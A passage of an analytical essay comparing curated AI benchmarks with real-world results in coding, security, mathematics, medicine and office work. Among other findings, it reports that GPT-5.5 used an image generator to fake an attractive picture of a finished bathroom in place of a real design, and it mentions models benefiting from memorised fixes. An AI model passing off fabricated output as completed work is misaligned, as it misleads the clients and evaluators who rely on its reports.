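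Tests can also miss plain errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that 7.8% of the passing changes from three systems were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) suggests a larger problem. It added tests designed to catch faulty solutions, and leading agents' scores fell by about 11 to 17 points. For example, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 77.4% to 65.4%. Some of that loss could be unfair if the new tests reject valid solutions, as many of the original ones did. The maintainers' gap is larger still, which makes sense because they also judged code quality.

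### Short requests in place of bug reports

A GitHub issue is written fairly carefully, while someone using a coding assistant may just type "this crashes on empty input, fix it." In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote benchmark issues in the style of real user requests. According to Kim, Gwon and colleagues in *RealSWE* (2026), this rewriting changed several properties of each issue at once, so it was hard to tell which properties affected the score.

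To separate these properties, Kim and colleagues compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse. The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, keeping the code and tests the same.

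All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest scorer, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The ranking also changed slightly, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second.

Casual wording had almost no effect when the information stayed the same. Leaving out the steps to reproduce a bug, or the details of the user's computer, made no consistent difference either. For bug fixes, removing the statement of what the program should have done lowered the scores of the four models tested by 8 points on average, several times as much as removing all the other extra details together.

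This is the closest software equivalent to the medical experiments on narrative completeness, and the loss is moderate. That loss may overstate how hard it is to work from a short request. If a request doesn't say what the program should do, a model may choose a reasonable behavior that the hidden tests reject. OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks for this kind of vagueness, and the rewriting reintroduces some of it. A real user could also answer the model's questions or correct a wrong guess.

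The choice of tasks probably enlarged the drop further. Kim and colleagues used only issues that contained every type of information in their scheme, about a third of the total, so that they would have something to remove. Issues that were already incomplete would have lost less. They also didn't test the strongest models, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

Real sessions also involve several kinds of work. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from software engineers using JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In these, people asked questions about the code, planned changes, requested reviews and reorganized existing code, often switching between these activities. A benchmark made from issues covers only part of this work. In a pilot, the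 researchers split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several steps, which roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the success rate. Working in stages therefore doesn't seem to be a big obstacle. But the pilot used benchmark tasks, so it doesn't show how agents handle the wider mix of requests.

### Repair tools on other people's bugs

Rewriting a task changes the description of a bug but not the bug itself. In 2019, Durieux and colleagues varied the bugs instead, running the same 11 repair tools on different collections. These tools, which predate modern language models, automatically edited a Java program until its tests passed. Researchers had evaluated nearly all tools of this type on Defects4J.

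| Collection | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 21% | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 15% | 65% |
| Bears | 251 | 10% | 53% |

The patches in this table passed the tests but may not be correct repairs. Every tool's results depended significantly on whether the bugs came from Defects4J.

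Durieux and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The tools' developers may have tuned their software to run smoothly on Defects4J. The collection may contain more bugs of a type the tools can fix, or isolating the repairs may have made the bugs easier. In one case, the isolated "before" version already contained a new function with part of the logic needed for the repair, because the collection's builders had counted that function as background code. A tool that assembles patches from existing code could have copied that logic.

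They consider the first explanation the most plausible, and the error rates partly support it. The tools produced a patch in 12.7% of all attempts on Defects4J and 2.4% on Bugs.jar. Without the attempts that ended in an error, the rates are about 16% and 7%, so technical failures account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it. The tools almost never hit an error on IntroClassJava, which consists of small student programs, but they still produced a patch in only 4% of attempts.

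Bugs.jar also shows that similar selection rules don't guarantee similar scores. It uses the same strategy as Defects4J to find bugs, but in different and generally larger projects. Researchers who measure progress on one collection for years can unintentionally build tools that fit that collection.

### Looking for security flaws in ordinary code

The largest drop in scores from curated to realistic software data is in detecting security flaws. In these tests, a model reads a function, a small unit of code, and decides whether it contains a flaw. Researchers usually report an *F1 score*, which combines the share of flaws the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 scored 68.26% on the older BigVul dataset and 3.09% on their own dataset,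 PrimeVul.

Much of this drop came from faults in the older data. Its builders labeled a function as flawed if developers had changed it while fixing a flaw, but only 25% of the BigVul functions labeled as flawed really were. In addition, 12.7% of the flawed functions in its test set were exact copies of code in the training set. A model could do well by recognizing copied code or learning which functions developers tend to edit. The old score was therefore partly meaningless, and the 65-point gap doesn't measure how much harder realistic code is.

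The proportion of flawed code also affects a detector's F1 score. A detector that flags 80% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones would score 86% if half of the functions were flawed, but only 47% if 3% were, as in PrimeVul. The detector is equally good in both cases, but most of its warnings are false in the second because there is much more sound code to flag by mistake. A developer would have to read through all of those warnings.

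This makes some newer results hard to compare with the old ones. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 got 69.5% of its answers right on PrimeVul, with an F1 score of 73.7%. Both figures can be true only if at least 43% of the functions tested were flawed, so the test can't have used PrimeVul's natural mix. On such a test, a program that labeled every function as flawed would get an F1 score of about 60% or more.

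A better test gives the model both the flawed function and its repaired version. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on such pairs in 2024. In *TREAT*, GPT-4.1 labeled both versions correctly in 90.8% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions flawed in 72.4% of them. Progress has been large for at least one model, but uneven across models.

Other tests from late 2025 still found poor results. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), the best model had an F1 score of 20.7%. A simple program that used only measurements of the code, not what the code did, scored 20.3%. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) tested two trained detectors and four open language models on 200 recent flaws from Linux and the Chromium browser, along with the other functions in the same files. About 2% of the 13,326 functions were flawed. The detectors and models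 did much worse than earlier benchmarks had suggested, and most couldn't reliably tell a flawed function from its repaired version.

Even that collection is easier than a real search in one respect, because every file in it contains a flaw. But it is also harder, because many flaws depend on how several functions interact, and a model that sees one function at a time may lack the information it needs. Agents such as Claude Mythos Preview can explore and run the whole program, and have found serious flaws in real products. The poor scores show that results on the older datasets greatly exaggerated what detectors could do, but they are weak evidence about the best current agents.

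### Tasks that reject correct answers

Most of the evidence so far suggests that curated software tasks make AI look more capable than it is. OpenAI's audits give the main reason to expect the opposite. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create.

OpenAI examined the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

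One task asked for a program to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the human developer had created for the fix. A model that solved the problem but chose another name would fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tests like this in 2023, and OpenAI's reviewers had checked the tests again in 2024, but neither check removed this one. Another task described only one bug, but its tests covered all three separate bugs that the original pull request had fixed.

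The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so the true share may be higher. A model that failed all 82 couldn't score above 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

The faults also made high scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in at least one, its reasoning included a detail from a later release of the software. A model that remembers the human fix can guess the unstated requirement, so contamination helps more when the tests are unfair. Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark.

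The maintainers' review is some evidence that unfair rejections were less common in practice, at least for older models. In a side check, maintainers looked at 31 AI-written changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid change in only one task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. More of weaker models' failures come from wrong code, so unfair tests lower their scores less.

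OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that would accept an incomplete fix.

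The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks presumably had tests that were too easy, but the reviewers gave overly easy tests as the main fault in only 4% to 9% of all tasks, which isn't quite enough to explain 10 points. On others, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required. We therefore can't correct the score by removing the broken tasks from the total and assuming the model failed them.

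These audits support OpenAI's argument that taking more tasks straight from real projects wouldn't necessarily give a truer measure of ability. Developers wrote the issues and tests for colleagues who could discuss them, and a model that sees only the issue may have no way to learn what the tests require. A model that scores low on such tasks might still succeed at work, where it could ask. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should make the marking fairer, but if the developers also want to test how a model handles an ordinary bug report, they will have to leave some requests unclear and let the model ask about them.

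## Competition problems and open problems in mathematics and programming

Experts have long written contest problems specifically to test people. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day to write proofs. A setter therefore needs a short, exact statement and a solution that a strong student can find in an hour or two with school mathematics. Setters also prefer problems that depend on one elegant idea, since long calculations mostly test patience. Some contests, such as the AIME, require a single number as the answer, so a machine can mark it.

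### What a contestant knows before starting

Contestants can exploit these requirements, above all by relying on the fact that a solution exists. Suppose someone writes the numbers from 1 to 10 on a board. In each move, you erase two numbers and write their difference. After nine moves, one number is left. Can it be 0?

There are about 2.6 billion ways to play, far too many to try by hand. But a contestant knows the solution fits on a page. If the answer is yes, a few minutes of play should produce an example. If none turns up, the answer is probably no, and some short argument must rule out every game at once. The obvious approach is to find a property that no move can change, so the contestant starts testing simple properties of the board.

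One of these is whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing 7 and 3 with 4 lowers the sum by 6. In general, replacing a and a smaller number b with a − b lowers the sum by 2b, which is always even. The sum starts at 55, so it stays odd, and the last number can't be 0.

Nothing in the rules of the game suggests that property. The contestant looked for such a property because somebody had chosen the problem for its short solution. A mathematician who met a similar question in research, too large to check by computer, wouldn't know whether to keep looking for an example, try to prove there is none, or give up.

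The other requirements also help contestants. When a problem asks only for a number, a contestant can work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and skip the proof. The AIME accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a contestant can reject an approach that gives any other answer. Problem setters also rarely include a condition that the solution doesn't need, so an unused condition suggests that the contestant has missed something.

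A model trained on thousands of contest problems has probably learned the same habits. An evaluator could measure how much these habits help by mixing in problems that have no short solution or lack a necessary condition, and checking whether the model notices.

### From olympiad gold to open problems

We can no longer learn much about the best models from contests. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the IMO in mid-2025 (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had done so on the latest IMO. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, by the end of 2025 models were also solving extremely hard problems that only top experts were supposed to be able to solve, although those problems had been designed to be solvable.

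The same generation of models achieved much less in research. They had solved several open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but Epoch AI questioned whether these were significant and how hard anyone had tried to solve them before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how some of the "solved" problems had been settled years earlier.

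In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed at least five of its ten attempts were correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The mathematicians who set the test already had answers to all ten problems, so even these were chosen from problems known to be solvable.

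Three months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced and had been open since 1859. People had listed both problems without knowing whether they could be solved.

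Skeptics who said in 2025 that olympiad medals didn't amount to research ability were right about the models of the time, but later models did show that ability. A model first solved a famous open problem ten months after models first won gold medals. Contest scores were a good sign that models would improve at research, but nobody could have predicted the ten-month gap from them. This is also a single sequence of events, so it doesn't establish that research success will follow contest success in other fields.

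### Ten successes out of how many?

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, which it called "a selection" (The Algorithmic Bridge). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the results as an impressive display but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. A mathematics account on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%.

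A company that announces only its successes selects problems after seeing the results, which can only make the system look more reliable. An editor chooses cases before the system sees them, and that choice can raise or lower the score. When only successes are announced, *s* in the selection formula depends on the result and is zero for every failure, so the success rate among announced problems is 100%, whatever the system's true rate.

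The number of successes also depends on the number of attempts. A system that solves 1% of 4,000 problems and one that solves 20% of 200 will each have 40 results, so readers need to know the number of attempts to estimate how likely either system is to solve the next problem. Failed attempts don't make the results less valuable as mathematics, because they don't affect whether a proof is correct.

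### The 4,000-problem run

OpenAI's next large release included the number of problems attempted. On October 6, it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had been given about 4,000 problems. The share with a reported result is therefore 372 / 4,000, or about 9.3%. Many problems had more than one manuscript, so dividing 722 by 4,000 would overstate the share at 18%.

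OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 234 are therefore full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted. Counting only full solutions is safer for comparisons, because it is hard to say in advance what will count as progress, and a generous judge can find some in a failed attempt.

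Errors in the manuscripts hardly change these rates. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Even if each was the only manuscript on its problem, excluding all three would lower the overall rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts used as much on average, the whole run took about 12,000 hours, or 51 hours for each full solution. A mathematician who wanted to use the model on their own problem would need the 51-hour figure, because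 they couldn't know beforehand whether the model would succeed.

OpenAI says that at least one of the model's proofs didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more computing. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

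OpenAI had given the number of attempts, so the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was mistaken when he complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate" (Marcus, 2026, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). His complaint that OpenAI had barely described its procedure is fairer. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. For the others, outsiders can't check whether the prompt hinted at an approach or told the model that a solution existed, which contestants know about their problems.

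The 9.3% also depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose, and OpenAI gave no rule for choosing them in its announcement. A list with more minor conjectures would probably have produced a higher rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the figure with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the lower rate would mean the model got worse only if the two lists were about equally difficult.

### Lists that don't depend on the outcome

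To avoid choosing problems after seeing the results, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole of 1992 to 2025. On average, fewer than one a year was resolved in that earlier period, and the recent pace is at least 70 times as fast.

A ranking like this is better evidence than a list of successes because it includes the problems AI failed to solve. If AI had solved ten of 100 famous problems and made no progress on the rest, the ranking would show that. But the rule for ranking problems has to be independent of the outcome. Papers mention a problem more often once somebody has solved it, so a ranking based on the latest papers would favor solved problems. Using only papers published before the wave of AI results would avoid this bias.

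The rates so far measure different things:

| Record | Problems | Resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August results | About 500, by rumor | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI's October run, full solutions | About 4,000 | 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October run, any reported result | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Most-discussed problems, over six months | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The last row covers everything that any person or company achieved, with any number of attempts, so it isn't the success rate of any one system. The October run, in contrast, was mostly one attempt per problem by one model. Famous problems also attract more effort. The 32% therefore reflects how fast the field is progressing, and the 6% is closer to what one user could expect from one model.

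The October run suggests that models do better on famous open problems than on obscure ones, even though few people have tried the easy ideas on the obscure ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the run's apparent solutions among the "top 500" open problems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the rate there was 18%, about twice the rate for the whole run. The comparison is rough because language models ranked the problems, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) states that it isn't an expert consensus. Models may do better on famous problems because they can build on a large literature of partial results.

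Another fixed list is Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, the list's creators wanted to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results. Around the time of the August results, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

For this list, Epoch AI selects only problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a computer program. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. A program can check such a grid quickly, but most theorems can't be checked by testing one object.

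Neither count supports the idea that AI does well mainly on problems of this kind, where one lucky find settles the matter. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A computer can check a general proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But a benchmark that requires formal proofs may understate what a model can do, because the model could have the right idea and still fail if the proof is hard to formalize. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page paper whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

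The share of solved problems on a list can also rise without AI. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems tracks a database of Erdős's problems in which the resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2%. The tracker doesn't record who or what solved each problem, so some of the increase is the work of people without AI, and some may come from updates to old entries.

### Are solved problems a proxy for understanding?

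In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They say that solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The proxy worked well for people because someone who proved a famous conjecture had nearly always understood something new and could explain it to others. That link is weaker if a model can produce hundreds of proofs in one release and mathematicians then need months to read them.

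A defender of the 2026 results can reply that open problems are not teachable cases, because nobody knew the answers or had arranged the facts to lead to them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI succeeds only on problems prepared for it, but the medalists object to what counts as success.

Well-known open problems have also been selected. Terence Tao, one of the medalists, points out that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Most would teach us nothing, because they connect to no other question or are too easy or too hard for known methods. Tao (2026) worries that the good ones could become scarce. A well-known open problem has thus been chosen because it is instructive, and mathematicians have spent years making its statement exact. Much of research is turning a vague idea into such a statement, so a model that proves a conjecture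 hasn't shown that it could have posed it.

Early reactions suggest that mathematicians can learn from at least some of the AI proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick: replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used it to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. But Sauer already knew the trick, which made them easier to appreciate than they would be for most readers.

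In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position between the two sides. He thinks mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 groups of results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, not as a reason to regret the results. This seems right, because the solved problems are strong evidence that AI can prove things people couldn't, but much weaker evidence that anyone has understood the proofs.

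### Programming contests and less exact tasks

Contestants can often tell from a programming contest problem how fast their solution must be. The statement includes the largest input the program will face, and the program usually has a few seconds to run. If the input has at most 20 items, the program can try all of the roughly one million ways to choose some of them. If it can have 200,000, comparing every pair would take about 20 billion steps, so the contestant knows to look for a method that avoids this. A developer with a slow program has no such hint and may not know whether a faster method exists.

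Contest websites such as Codeforces rate programmers by their results against one another, as in chess. In February 2025, OpenAI reported ratings of 808 for GPT-4o (11th percentile) and 2,724 for o3 (99.8th percentile). On the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's best score was 33% and o3's was about 72%. o3 scored higher on both measures, so the contest ratings contained information about engineering skill.

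But they were a poor guide to how good the models were. Few people would expect one of the best contest programmers in the world to fail at 28% of these repairs, most of which reviewers thought would take an experienced developer less than an hour. Unfair tests explain some of the failures, but even if o3 failed every task that OpenAI later found faulty (16% of the benchmark), it also failed another 12%. We can't put a number on the gap between the contest and repair results, because one is a percentile and the other is a share of tasks.

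Contests with no single right answer are a useful intermediate case. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, programmers had ten hours to find the best solution to a planning problem too complex to solve perfectly. An OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Two months later, at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where answers are either right or wrong, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, and the best student team solved 11.

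The systems and opponents were different, but the second-place finish suggests that removing the single right answer lowered the AI's performance very little. The AtCoder contest still had an exact scoring rule, which the system could use to test one idea after another. Ordinary software work often has no such rule, and maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes often would not accept them just because they passed the tests.

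An exact goal can also differ from what a user wants. One of the October results is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. The standard method takes about n log n steps for an input of size n, while the new one takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, as Aaronson writes it. This is a theoretical advance because the number of steps grows more slowly with input size. But the saving is far too small to notice on any input a computer could hold, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon.

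## Results when AI systems are given routine work

An AI system can perform poorly in a clinic or an office even if the model is good. Photographs may be blurred, the advice may arrive after the doctor has decided, or the staff may ignore it. Curated tests avoid these problems because the evaluator supplies usable input and reads every answer. The studies of o1 on emergency charts and of AMIE in a clinic used realistic patients, but they mainly compared diagnoses. Trials in working clinics can also measure how much patients benefit from a model's skill.

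### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in Thailand photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and specialists check the photographs for early damage. Google built a system that could grade the photographs immediately. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on 25,326 stored images from the national screening program. The system caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the program's human graders caught 74%. The test included only images that were good enough to grade.

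Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly dark room for taking photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day. The rejections frustrated nurses who thought a person could have read the images. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

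If patients with and without the disease were equally likely to have their photographs rejected, a system that catches 97% of cases in gradable photographs would catch about 77% of all cases when 79% of photographs are gradable (0.79 × 0.97). The remaining patients could get a diagnosis only by making an extra trip.

The system was arguably right to refuse to grade blurred photographs. The problems were poor photographs and a workflow with no quick way to handle rejected ones. A later trial at nine Thai clinics supports this reading. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for retina specialists. Its lead over people was smaller than in the 2019 test, but it was also compared with better-qualified people.

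### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, also had to solve a workflow problem. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes for mistakes. The first version ran only when the clinician pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff audited 100 of its answers, rated 85 of them at least 4 out of 5, and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice.

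The second version ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician had to read a red warning before continuing. The developers first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The developers also had to relax the rules for red warnings about incomplete histories, because these warnings appeared so often that clinicians might have stopped reading them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since even good advice was little use if it arrived late.

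The trial covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and nobody picked the patients for their teaching value. About half of the clinicians had the new version of the tool. Independent physicians reviewed written records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those clinicians. About 5.5 fewer visits in every 100 had a diagnostic error, which implies that roughly a third of visits without the tool had one.

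Korom and colleagues note that models often beat physicians on benchmarks, but this had not yet brought measurable benefits in live care. Their own trial found a real improvement, at least in the records. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. The tool warned clinicians about missing details, so some of this drop may reflect better note-keeping more than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain that difference. Most patients in both groups felt better, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Almost all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

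### Mammograms from ordinary screening

In Sweden, a system kept its advantage when radiologists used it to screen unselected women. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) had tested an earlier version of the software on 2,652 examinations, of which 653, or about 25%, showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% do. Across pairs of one examination with cancer and one without, the software gave the higher score to the one with cancer 84% of the time, compared with 81% for the average radiologist.

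Researchers tested AI in ordinary breast screening, where a three-point lead measured on a collection that is a quarter cancers could easily have disappeared. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

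The percentages are shares of all the cancers found, either at screening or before the next one, so they depend on how many were found in total. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If 100 cancers were found in the other group, 74 at screening and 26 later, then 12% fewer later cancers would give the AI group about 23. For those 23 to be 19.5% of the AI group's total, that total would have to be about 118.

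Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the 18 extra cancers would otherwise have been found after the study, or never. Finding a cancer years earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial is strong evidence that the software finds more cancers in routine use, but weaker evidence about how much women benefit.

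Mammography was an easier setting for AI software than the Thai clinics because trained staff take the images with standard equipment and a radiologist would have read every one anyway. The software could therefore fit into an existing routine without sending anyone on an extra trip.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

For office work, the gap between curated scores and results is much larger. *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of professional tasks such as writing reports and making spreadsheets. It covers occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, when tasks are weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The company Mercor has written an extension with tasks that aren't public, and lists both scores.

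| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Fable 5 scores lowest on the original tasks and highest on the new ones. If the new tasks were only harder, we would expect the models' ranking to stay roughly the same. The reversal suggests some developers had tuned their models to the public tasks, or that those tasks were in the models' training data. Mercor sells evaluation data, so it benefits if people distrust the public version.

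The Remote Labor Index uses projects from working freelancers in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

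The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the rate was 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scored about ten times as high on the original GDPval as on the index's freelance projects.

These projects had been filtered for solvability, since a professional had finished every one, and each came with a brief and the client's files. Many were still hard for AI because they require the model to operate graphical software and judge how something looks, which current agents do badly. When a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. The failure was the model's, since it had suitable software and a clear request.

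The faked picture also shows why such work is hard to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, whose projects people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the rate at which people accepted them, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. It ranked the models almost correctly but overestimated how often a client would accept their work. In Nairobi, GPT-4.1 likewise found a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians did.

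Scale Labs, which helped build the index, reports that human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they would judge the same projects successful. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better test conditions. The newer models could use more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2%. The increase from 4.2% to 15.8% on 240 projects is too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the model itself.

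### One company's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho picked tasks from their own job, and the AI failed all of them. In a larger round in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without help.

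In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded AI systems' work against the standards they use for each other. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 65%, which is the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

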